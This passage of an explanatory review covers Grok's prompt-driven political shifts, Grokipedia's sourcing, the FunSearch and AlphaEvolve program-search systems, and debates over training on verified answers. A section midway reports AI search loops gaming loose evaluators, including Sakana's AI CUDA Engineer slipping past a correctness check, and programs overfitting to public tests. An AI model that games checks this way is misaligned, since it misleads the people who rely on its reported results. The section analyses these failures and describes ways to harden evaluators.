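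The test only partly recreated Grok's behaviour. Questions sent through the API lack the thread of posts that Grok sees on X, and a test based on published prompts would miss the unpublished lines that xAI blamed for the July incident. The survey also measures ideology rather than accuracy, so an answer that moved to the right would get the same score whether it became more or less accurate.

### Whether any change uncovered a truth

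None of these accounts includes an unpopular claim by Grok that later evidence confirmed. Many of the best-known shifts in its answers concern questions that evidence can't settle. The public radio station WUSF (2025) reports that when Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised a fix by morning, and the answer changed to low fertility rates. The change replaced one value judgment with another, which Musk shares.

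Grok's answers on political violence since 2016 are easier to check. With the prompt of 16 May, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent. In June it told a user on X that right-wing violence "tends to be more deadly", a claim that several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media". With the prompt of 6 July, Grok answered that the left "has been associated with more violent incidents". The June and July answers don't strictly contradict each other, because one is about deaths and the other is about the number of incidents. But the different instruction is enough to explain the change, and The Decoder mentions no new study behind it.

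Grok did state minority views on climate change that scientists have tested extensively. Scientific American's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* quotes an estimate that about 10% of Grok's claims were misleading, including some that blamed solar cycles or natural variability. According to the same estimate, no other major model did this.

Musk also asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", to use in training Grok. The replies included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real, that Michelle Obama is a man and that COVID-19 vaccines caused millions of unexplained deaths. Czopek chose these examples because they are false, so they can't be used to estimate what share of the replies was true, but they show that asking for unpopular claims is a poor way to find true ones. All these claims were already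 in circulation, so even a correct one would have been a minority view, not new knowledge.

### The case for correcting the sources

xAI's best argument is that other models have biases too, which they inherit from their sources, and that a developer who does nothing simply passes them on. There is good evidence for the bias. Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Persuaders*, ran a simulated US presidential vote with 18 models, which preferred the Democratic nominee to the Republican. The preference was stronger in models that developers had trained further to follow instructions than in the original versions. So the text collection isn't the only cause, and the developers' own training adds to the lean.

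A study of the 2026 US midterm elections compared Grok with a rival directly. Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 races and demanded one name. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* describes the main test, and UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats* gives the results of a smaller one without internet search:

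| Model | With search, nearly 500 races | Without search, 30 races |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Democrat in 97% of answers | 24 Democrats, 1 Republican, 5 without a choice |
| Grok 4.7 | Republican in 92% of answers | 3 Democrats, 27 without a choice |

GPT's preference mostly remained when it couldn't search, which supports xAI's complaint about its rivals. GPT also searched more often for Democratic candidates and sometimes overlooked their Republican opponents, whereas Grok was more likely to look up both. But Grok's preference for Republicans disappeared without search, so it probably came from the queries and sources Grok chose. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39% of Grok's answers, and the website of the conservative group Turning Point Action appeared in 23%.

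Each request to Grok also included about 1,240 extra tokens that the researchers could not see or remove, so hidden instructions may have contributed to the results. The test shows little about ordinary use, because the consumer versions of both chatbots declined to recommend a candidate when asked directly. OpenAI made the same objection.

Adding posts from X doesn't reliably balance a left-leaning press either. APARC, a Stanford research centre on Asia, reports a study by Hall and Miyazaki in which adding X searches made political recommendations in Japan lean further left. They had expected the opposite because of the debate on X in the United States.

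Even if the media lean left, Grok would need to know the size of the bias to correct for it, just as a shopkeeper can subtract 2 kilograms if she knows that her scale reads 2 kilograms too high. xAI's line doesn't give the size, which also varies by subject. Suppose three independent newspapers, each right 70% of the time, report that a factory closed, and an X post with a reliability of 60% reports that it didn't. By the calculation used for the mill fire, the odds are about 8.5 to 1 that it closed. If Grok treats the newspapers as no better than coin tosses, the odds become 1.5 to 1 that it didn't. That would be right if the newspapers were that unreliable on this subject, but the prompt provides no way to find out.

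Fox News' *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* quotes an xAI spokesperson who in 2026 called Grok 4.20 "the only non-woke AI in existence" and promised "evidence-based answers". Musk's evidence was that Grok answered with a plain "No" when asked whether America is on stolen land, while ChatGPT and Claude answered "yes" and Gemini answered that the matter is complex. The answer depends on what counts as stealing land, so the comparison shows that Grok gives the answer Musk favors, but not that it is more accurate.

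### Grokipedia

On 27 October 2025, Musk launched Grokipedia, an AI-generated encyclopedia meant as an alternative to Wikipedia. Comparing the two could show whether distrusting mainstream sources leads to better accounts of the same subjects.

*What did Elon change?* (2025) compared Grokipedia and Wikipedia in full and found that 56% of the Grokipedia articles it collected were adapted from Wikipedia under its open licence. These were on average 90% similar to the originals. Across the whole site, Grokipedia's articles were much longer than Wikipedia's and cited twice as many sources, but a smaller share of those sources came from reliable websites and a larger share from unreliable ones.

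The design of the reliability comparison partly favours Wikipedia, because one of its two sets of ratings came from Wikipedia's editors, who avoid sources they rate poorly. Grokipedia also cited the neo-Nazi website Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy website InfoWars 34 times, while the English Wikipedia cited neither. These are tiny numbers for a whole encyclopedia, and some citations may only document what those sites publish.

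*Epistemic Substitution* (2025) compared the sources of 1,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles with those of their Grokipedia counterparts. It now includes a second sample of 200 articles on core topics, collected in September 2026. In both samples, academic works and news reports made up a smaller share of Grokipedia's citations than of Wikipedia's. Grokipedia's academic share was lower in 69% of the heavily edited pairs and 88% of the core-topic pairs. Its articles had more sources in total but fewer citations per 1,000 words, because they were much longer.

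The two studies disagree about academic sources. *What did Elon change?* found that Grokipedia relied on them more than Wikipedia did. The results may differ because one study covered the whole site and the other covered prominent subjects, or because the studies classified websites differently. Both found that Grokipedia relied less on news media than Wikipedia did, as one would expect when the company behind it tells its chatbot to assume the media are biased.

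Neither comparison of sources measures accuracy. An article with few academic citations can be correct, and one adapted from Wikipedia will repeat Wikipedia's mistakes. Specialists could test accuracy directly by taking statements on which the two encyclopedias disagree and checking each against the primary evidence, without knowing which encyclopedia it came from. If Grokipedia were right in a good share of those cases, that would support xAI's approach better than any of the prompt changes has.

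## Program search with automatic scoring: FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

xAI told Grok to make only well-substantiated claims but supplied no procedure for checking them. In program search, people write the checking procedure before the model writes anything. The model proposes computer programs, an evaluator runs and scores them, and the best ones go back into the model's prompt. Google DeepMind's systems FunSearch and AlphaEvolve have used this method to find mathematical objects better than any on record.

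### The loop

A user supplies a simple starting program and the evaluator, which is itself a program. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It takes a few high-scoring programs from its database and puts them in a prompt.
2. The language model writes a changed version.
3. The evaluator runs the new program and discards it if it crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid result.
4. If the result is valid, the program goes into the database with its score.

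One example problem is to fit 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Each program outputs a centre (x, y) and a radius r for every circle. The evaluator checks that each circle lies inside the square, which requires x and y to be between r and 1 − r. For each of the 325 pairs of circles, it also checks that the distance between the centres is at least the sum of the two radii. If every check passes, the score is the sum of the radii.

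Like the program that checks factors of 8,051, this evaluator does not check answers against any text. An unpublished packing therefore scores higher than one from a textbook if its radii have a larger sum.

The loop can also reach programs that the model would almost never write in a single attempt. Suppose a good program differs from the starting one by ten edits, and the model makes each of the right edits once in 100 attempts. It would make all ten together about once in 10²⁰ attempts. If each edit raises the score on its own, the system can keep them one at a time and needs only about 1,000 attempts. This doesn't work when the edits help only in combination. During the search, the prompt changes but the model's parameters stay the same, unlike in systems that retrain the model on accepted outputs.

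### FunSearch and the cap set problem

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain et al., 2023) introduced FunSearch. Its best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a set of points with coordinates 0, 1 or 2, no three of which lie on a line. Three different points lie on a line here if they add up to a multiple of 3 in every coordinate. In two dimensions, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. With (2,2) added, they would no longer be a cap set, because (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) add up to (3,3).

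Mathematicians know the largest possible size of a cap set, a set of points with no three in a line, only for up to six dimensions. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points, and they form far too many sets to check them all. The researchers wrote a fixed program skeleton that starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the highest-priority point that doesn't complete a line. The model wrote only the function that assigns the priorities. To keep the programs diverse, FunSearch developed several separate populations. Every four hours, it replaced the programs in the worse half of the populations with copies of good programs from the other half.

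FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, more than anyone had found before. Any two points determine the one point that would complete their line, so a computer can verify the result by checking 130,816 pairs. Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that beating the best known result clearly indicates that the model didn't retrieve it from its training text. The argument is good if the published records are complete. Only 4 of 140 runs reached 512 points.

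People contributed more to a related result. As the dimension n grows, the size of the largest cap set grows roughly like Cⁿ, where the exact value of C is unknown. FunSearch first raised the lower bound on C from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read the program and noticed that it treated certain groups of coordinates alike. They restricted the search to sets with that symmetry and reached 2.2202, so about four fifths of the gain came after people interpreted the first result. The best upper bound was 2.756, which still left a wide gap.

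### AlphaEvolve

FunSearch evolved a single function of up to 20 lines and needed about a million outputs from a fairly weak model. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, can change whole files of several hundred lines and needs only thousands of outputs. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that used two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick suggestions and Gemini 2.0 Pro for fewer, better ones. The program it evolves can either construct the object directly or search for it by trying millions of candidates. Such a search can test many candidates without further calls to the language model, which take much more compute.

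On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. The matches are weak evidence of discovery, because the known answer may have been in the training text. But many of the matched constructions are probably already the best possible, so AlphaEvolve could not have beaten them.

The most publicised result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices, which are tables of numbers. The school method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 matrix of 2×2 blocks, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve evolved a search program that found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers. Novikov and colleagues call this the first improvement on Strassen's method in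 this setting in 56 years.

Saving one multiplication matters because the method can be applied recursively. If a programmer splits a large matrix into a 4×4 grid of blocks, and splits each block the same way, the work for an n×n matrix grows like n^2.807 with 49 multiplications and n^2.792 with 48. This works only if the method stays valid when the entries are themselves matrices, for which A × B and B × A usually differ.

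That condition is essential to the claim of novelty. For ordinary and complex numbers, the order of multiplication doesn't matter, and Rosowski (2019), in *Fast Commutative Matrix Algorithm*, had already used this to save multiplications. His formula for an l×n matrix times an n×m matrix, with n even, is

n(lm + l + m − 1) / 2

With l, m and n all equal to 4, this gives 4 × 23 / 2 = 46. So a single pair of 4×4 complex matrices could already be multiplied with fewer multiplications than AlphaEvolve's method needs. Methods that rely on swapping factors generally don't carry over to blocks, though Rosowski showed that some with special properties do. AlphaEvolve's result improves on Strassen's among methods that work for blocks, and describing it only as 48 multiplications for complex matrices overstates it by leaving out that restriction.

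Even among methods for blocks, the lowest known number of multiplications depends on the arithmetic. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, note that researchers had already reached 47 for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. They also give a 48-multiplication method that uses only fractions, which removes the need for complex numbers. AlphaEvolve's result was correct and new, but within weeks these three researchers had a more widely usable version.

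### A larger test on 67 problems

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 solved and unsolved problems. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known answer in most cases, improved on it in several and fell short in others. The researchers, who included the leading mathematician Terence Tao, think experts could probably have matched some of the improvements with conventional methods. They saw scale as the main advantage, since a problem usually took no more than a few hours to set up.

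One of the improvements concerns Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction and should have as few points as possible. In a three-dimensional grid with p points along each side, where p is a prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a set of at most

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. For p = 13, that is 697 of the 2,197 points in the grid. The best earlier formula had the same first two terms and a less precise remainder, so the improvement is small. The evaluator had tested the construction only on particular primes. To show that it works for all of them, the researchers used another AI system to write a proof and a third to translate it into Lean.

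AlphaEvolve's four-dimensional construction was identical to a published one outside a three-dimensional part of the grid, apart from trivial changes of variables. The researchers hadn't given AlphaEvolve that publication, and they consider the result a great example of finding deep structure. But the underlying model may have learned the published construction in training. The evaluator's score doesn't show whether AlphaEvolve recalled most of the construction and improved the rest or found all of it independently.

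Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve excels at finding constructions "already within reach of current mathematics" that nobody had taken the time to discover. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights.

### Programs that exploit a loose scorer

A program can score well by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator instead of solving the problem. Georgiev and colleagues report this "cheating phenomenon". In one case, a condition had to hold everywhere, but the evaluator tested it only at separate points.

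Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on to 1. The function (x − 0.05)² − 0.001 passes all eleven checks, with a value of 0.0015 at both 0 and 0.1. At 0.05, which the evaluator skips, it is −0.001. A search through thousands of programs will tend to find such gaps if they lead to higher scores.

A finer grid shrinks the gaps but doesn't close them. A safer evaluator also uses a limit on how fast the function can change. If the slope never exceeds L and the grid points are a distance h apart, the function can't fall more than Lh/2 below the lower of two neighbouring values. Here L is 1.9 and h is 0.1, so the evaluator should require a value of at least 0.095 at every grid point, and it would reject this function. It would also reject some valid functions, but fewer as the grid gets finer.

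In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used a similar loop to write the small programs that do calculations on Nvidia's chips. Sakana claimed these programs ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard code, but outside programmers soon found that one of them was slower. Sakana acknowledged that a memory flaw in the evaluation code had let some programs avoid the check for correct results. It then tightened the evaluator and revised its claims.

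A gain can also disappear without any loophole, because the search has fitted its programs to the particular test cases. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) rescored programs that four systems had evolved for programming contests, using the contests' private tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, the program from ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system, had improved on the public tests but lost 1,610 rating points on the private ones, while another system gained 1,606 points on the same problem.

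Random variation has a similar effect. If 100 equally good programs each get a slightly random score, the one with the highest score is just the luckiest. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, found this in systems that evolved sequences of model calls to solve competition mathematics problems. The winning sequences had been scored on three runs each, and their scores fell when the researchers ran each one ten times. Asking the model several times and taking the most common answer, a simple method designed by people, did better on new problems than any of the evolved sequences.

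Developers can avoid both problems by keeping some tests out of the search and by running the leading programs many more times before choosing one. These checks take more computation, so it makes sense to give every candidate a quick test and use the thorough one only on the few that pass.

### Equation discovery when memory doesn't help

Scientists also want to recover the formula behind a table of measurements. Researchers long tested programs for this on 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, which language models have probably memorised. *LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced 239 problems that recalling a textbook should do little to solve.

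In 111 of the problems, the Feynman equations are rearranged to solve for a different variable. For example, the kinetic energy formula E = mv²/2 might become m = 2E/v², so that the task is to find the formula for mass from data on energy and speed. The other 128 combine familiar terms with invented ones. A reaction rate might include the standard term −kA², where A is a concentration, and an artificial term such as kA²/(1 + βA⁴). These combined formulas are designed to be new to the model, but they don't describe any known process in nature.

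The best system recovered the right formula for 31.5% of the rearranged equations. Shojaee and colleagues' figures for the separate fields imply that no system solved more than about 14% of the 128 invented equations. The 28.1% they give as the best result on the invented equations applies only to the 25 from materials science.

On the original Feynman equations, the error dropped suddenly within the first few attempts, which suggests that the models remembered the answers. The rearranged equations were considerably harder, even when they were neither longer nor more complex. Part of this gap arose because the researchers removed every rearranged equation that a model could solve without seeing the data but kept all the originals. They also used small or old models, such as GPT-4o-mini, so the scores probably understate what current models can do.

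A system can find equations that fit the data without finding the correct formula. In materials science, one system's equations were within 10% of the correct value at every test point in 88% of the problems, but only 4% of its equations had the right form. The loop had rewarded a close fit, and many wrong formulas fit closely over a limited range. All the systems' errors grew outside that range. Fit to data is therefore a much weaker test of a proposed law of nature than the automatic check is of a proposed cap set.

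### Credit for the model, the search and the people

Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe the model in FunSearch as a source of varied, working programs "with occasionally interesting ideas", and their results didn't depend much on which model they used. The choice of model matters more in AlphaEvolve, which performed better when Novikov and colleagues gave it better models. On a fairly easy problem, Georgiev and colleagues found that a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one but could still beat the published record for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions.

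Gideoni and colleagues tested whether the elaborate search procedure was necessary. Their simplest alternative asks the model for many independent programs and keeps the best. Another, sequential sampling, shows the model a random selection of its earlier programs that ran without errors, without favouring the high-scoring ones. They compared both with ShinkaEvolve on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, spending $20 per method on each. Four of the results were:

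| Problem | AlphaEvolve (published) | ShinkaEvolve | Independent samples | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher is better) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

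Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems and AlphaEvolve on four. AlphaEvolve was probably favored by a much larger budget, but the simple methods used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is newer than AlphaEvolve's models. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so its exact rank is uncertain. Still, selecting high-scoring programs step by step seems to matter less on many of these problems than the example with ten edits suggests. The sphere problem is a clear exception, since neither the simple methods nor ShinkaEvolve came close to 593.

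How people formulate a problem can matter more than the search. For one of the nine problems, an uncertainty inequality, AlphaEvolve and all the other methods had lowered the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions. Every method reached 0.3482 with the same budget, an improvement about 20 times as large as the earlier one.

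A small hint can change the result. When Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a problem about another kind of point set without hints, it missed the best known size by a wide margin. They then told it that a set of that size existed, but not how to build one, and it eventually found several. On an open problem, nobody can be sure that such a hint is true, so success at rediscovering known results may overstate what the system can do without hints.

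People also spend time on the evaluator. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports only hours of preparation per problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led to valid solutions. Experience may explain the difference, since Georgiev and colleagues say they got better at prompting with practice and that specialists in a problem always got much better results than other users.

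Pelleriti and colleagues recorded 121 runs, each with 100 rounds, across four systems. The most common kind of edit only adjusted numbers in the program. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines an earlier edit had deleted. The researchers then took programs from the middle of the mathematical runs and tuned their numbers with a standard optimisation method, using only 24 evaluations each. In 13 of 15 cases, this matched or beat the best program of the whole run. So the language model's important contribution in those runs was the program's structure, which it had written by the middle, and much of the later work didn't need a language model.

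Pelleriti and colleagues also reran the prompts behind 36 improvements, ten times each. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically reached 76% of the improved program's score. They conclude that the gains are broadly reproducible, but this doesn't follow, because they compared total scores rather than gains. If the original improvement raised the score from 95 to 100, a new program that scores 76 is worse than the one the model started from.

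### Successors and expensive tests

Several open-source systems now use the same approach. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. Such rankings depend heavily on budgets and prompts. For instance, ShinkaEvolve reached its best circle packing in all three runs with expert hints in the prompt, but in only one of three without them.

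The method needs a more substantial change when each test is slow or expensive, as in chemistry, because testing thousands of candidates becomes impractical. *Large Discovery Models* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds a statistical model that uses the results so far to predict how well each new candidate will do and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The system then tests candidates that look good or whose results would be most informative.

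In antibody design, this approach reached an average binding energy 18.2% lower (lower is better) than a language model reflecting on its own results, after 200 evaluations, but it was only competitive with an existing specialised method. In a task that balances several properties of a molecule, it improved a combined measure by about 62% over the language model alone and 63% over the statistical method alone. If a prediction is wrong, the system wastes a test or overlooks a good candidate, but it doesn't accept a bad one based on the prediction, because the actual evaluation decides.

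## Training on verified answers: new ability or better sampling?

AlphaEvolve changes the prompt but not the language model. Developers can also use a verifier to change the model, by training it on answers that pass. This method helped produce reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or only makes it succeed more often at what it could already do.

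### How the training works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) repeats three steps. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks each one, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the answers that passed more probable. In mathematics, the program usually compares the final answer with an answer key, and in programming, it runs tests.

One widely used algorithm, GRPO, judges each answer against the others in its group. An answer gets a reward r of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Its advantage determines how strongly training raises or lowers its probability:

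advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight answers pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from that problem. This seriously hinders discovery, because the model can learn only from correct answers it already sometimes produces. Needing an answer key also hinders discovery, since someone must have already solved each training problem.

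### Measuring what a model can reach

To find out whether a model can solve a problem at all, researchers let it try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

At p = 0.001, a single attempt succeeds 0.1% of the time, but 1,000 attempts include at least one success about 63% of the time. Researchers average this over all the problems in a test, and the better model at k = 1 may then be the worse one at large k. Here is an invented example with two problems:

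| Model | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training made the model much better on average, but it can no longer solve problem B.

### The case that training only improves sampling

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with the same models after RLVR. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models matched or overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version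 at k = 128.

They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it as training went on, both on those problems and on 821 others:

| Training steps | Training problems: pass@1 | Training problems: pass@256 | Other problems: pass@1 | Other problems: pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
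| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The single-attempt score rose throughout training, while the share of problems the model could solve at least once in 256 attempts fell. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained version solved 19 of those 23. In one stretch of a programming test, the base model solved 23 problems and the trained version solved 20, including only one that the base model had not solved.

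Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR concentrates a model's sampling on solutions it could already find and adds no fundamentally new reasoning. They also claim that all the reasoning of the trained models was already present in the base models. As evidence, they report that a base model gave the trained model's answers about as much probability as its own most likely answers, but they tested this on only two problems. The lists of solved problems also depend partly on luck, because a model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has only a 23% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. The steady decline in the table is stronger evidence because it comes from many more problems.

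Yue and colleagues point to two differences to explain why reinforcement learning produced new strategies in the board game Go but not in language models. A Go program chooses among at most 361 moves, whereas a language model chooses each token from a far larger vocabulary, so random exploration almost never produces anything sensible. A language model also starts with patterns learned from human text, which make its attempts coherent enough to earn some rewards but keep it close to familiar reasoning.

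The researchers contrast RLVR with distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did better than its base model at every k they tested. The teacher's text contained reasoning that the student would hardly ever have produced, though the teacher already had it.

### Guessed answers

A high pass@k can also come from guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has p = 0.001. With 1,024 attempts per problem, it would guess the correct answer at least once on about 64% of the problems.

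Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the final answer were correct. They compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with its RLVR version. The base model again caught up when only the final answer counted, but the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024 when the reasoning also had to be correct. The base model can't have memorised the 2025 problems, because they appeared after its training data ended.

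The advantage was less clear on two easier tests, and there was none on Minerva. Another language model, with 8 billion parameters, judged the reasoning. It made mistakes, so Wen and colleagues had it check each solution several times and confirmed some of the hardest cases by hand.

Guessing explains only part of the earlier result. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest AIME problems their models solved. The base model had at least one properly reasoned solution for five of six problems (leaving out one unclear case), and the trained model had one for four of six. They found the same pattern in programming, where a guess almost never passes a full set of tests.

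Wen and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why checking only final answers can improve reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts reason correctly, and that correct reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 10% of the time. In a large group of attempts, correct reasoning has an average advantage of about +1.5 and faulty reasoning about −0.4, so training favours correct reasoning. The theorem assumes that some sampled attempts already reason correctly, so it doesn't show that training can produce correct reasoning when none do. Training also rewards faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer. Late in Wen and colleagues' training run, the model got nearly every easy training question right, but a substantial fraction of those answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

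### Problems the base model never solves

A more direct test starts with problems the base model always fails to solve. For *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) built such problems from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players design factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a small programming language for the factories and explained it in the prompt. In one family of puzzles, the factory had to accept only robots whose tape contained a given sequence of colours. A 4-billion-parameter model attempted each of the 100 test puzzles 128 times and solved none.

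Training with pass-or-fail rewards produced no improvement, as the GRPO formula predicts. The researchers then gave partial credit for the share of test cases that a program passed. This stopped helping after about 100 steps, when complete solutions were still extremely rare. They switched back to pass-or-fail rewards. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then jumped, and the final model solved all the test puzzles.

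Each training step used 768 programs, so the 450-step wait included about 346,000 attempts. Even a success rate of one in 10,000 would have provided about 35 complete solutions to learn from.

This result refutes the claim that RLVR can never add an ability in any practical sense. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that training only reweights outputs that already had a nonzero probability, since even 12,800 failures are compatible with a success rate of one in 10,000. But that claim rules out very little, because standard models give almost any text a nonzero probability.

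On a harder family of puzzles, partial credit never led to a complete solution. In a separate experiment, the model was trained to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, and it then solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined two skills it had learned separately. It solved almost none of the problems that needed a qualitatively different idea, such as recognising a starting position from which the ball repeats its path forever. Those problems are the most like a scientific discovery. Partial credit also requires a way to measure progress, and nobody may know how to do that for an open problem.

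A very weak starting model can fail for the same reason as the untrained Manufactoria model. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) found RLVR ineffective for models with 3 billion parameters because they reasoned too poorly before training.

### Longer training and the results of 2026

Another reply is that the early experiments stopped too soon. Sun and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 study in which prolonged training helped a model solve letter puzzles its base version did poorly on. *Ring-Zero* (2026) tracked pass@1024 and pass@1 while training a trillion-parameter model. Pass@1024 rose at first and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. So training did widen the range of problems the model could solve, but further training mostly made it more reliable within that range.

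The total number of problems a model can solve may stay the same or fall even as training makes some new ones solvable, because others are lost. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the base model had failed 256 times. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. Part of the gain could be chance, since a second batch of 256 attempts would solve some of these problems without any training. In a more convincing experiment from the same paper, the model learned only from problems on which all eight attempts had failed, and its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Learning only from problems it often solved could lower its pass@256. Learning from problems with no successful attempts requires a training rule that penalises failures even when there is no success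 to compare them with, unlike the formula above.

Whether a model loses the ability to solve a problem seems to depend on how common the correct answer was before training. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), training helps when the model's most frequent answer is correct and does harm when the correct answer is present but outnumbered. A correct answer with a probability of 2% has a 15% chance of appearing at least once in eight attempts, so the verifier usually has nothing to reward on that problem. Meanwhile, training on other problems continues to change the model, and the correct answer can disappear even though the verifier would have accepted it. The paper proposes a way to protect such answers, but says that reaching new ones requires something else, such as distillation, search or tools.

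New ability and better sampling may also partly overlap. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can solve new problems by getting better at steps it already knows. If a solution takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, it succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds 61% of the time. Training that only improves the sampling of each step can therefore let a model solve, in most attempts, a problem it almost never solved before.

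### AlphaProof and a sound checker

A solution with faulty reasoning can still match an answer key. Google DeepMind avoided this problem with AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean and learns from those that Lean accepts. Avestimehr and colleagues treat this as the ideal case because a lucky guess can't pass Lean's check.

Lean can also check proofs without an answer key, so training can include unsolved problems. Mistakes in autoformalisation do less harm in training than in a claim to have solved a famous problem. If a model mistranslates an exercise and then proves the mistranslated version, the proof is still valid and useful for training.

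At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils, AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry solved four of the six problems, a silver-medal score. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand. During the contest, AlphaProof also trained on variations of the problems that it had generated. Such variations can help when every attempt at the original problem fails and so earns no reward, because the model may be able to prove an easier variation and learn from it.

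The competition's organisers already had solutions, so the theorems weren't new to the world. The medal score also doesn't show whether reinforcement learning gave the model new ability or only improved its sampling. To test that, researchers would have to try the same problems on the model from before reinforcement learning, with a very large number of attempts.

### Early successes that crowd out other truths

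Most of these experiments measure test scores. Avestimehr and colleagues' NOVA model describes what happens when developers use the same kind of loop to collect new truths. In each round, a language model generates candidates, a verifier accepts or rejects them, and the developers add the accepted ones to an archive and retrain the language model on it.

Let Qₜ(x) be the probability that the model produces output x in round t. Let B(x) be its probability under a fixed base distribution, for example that of the original model, and let sₜ(x) be a score that is higher for outputs the archive favours. The next round's probability is

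Qₜ₊₁(x) = Qₜ(x)^ρ × B(x)^(1−ρ) × exp(γ sₜ(x)) / Zₜ

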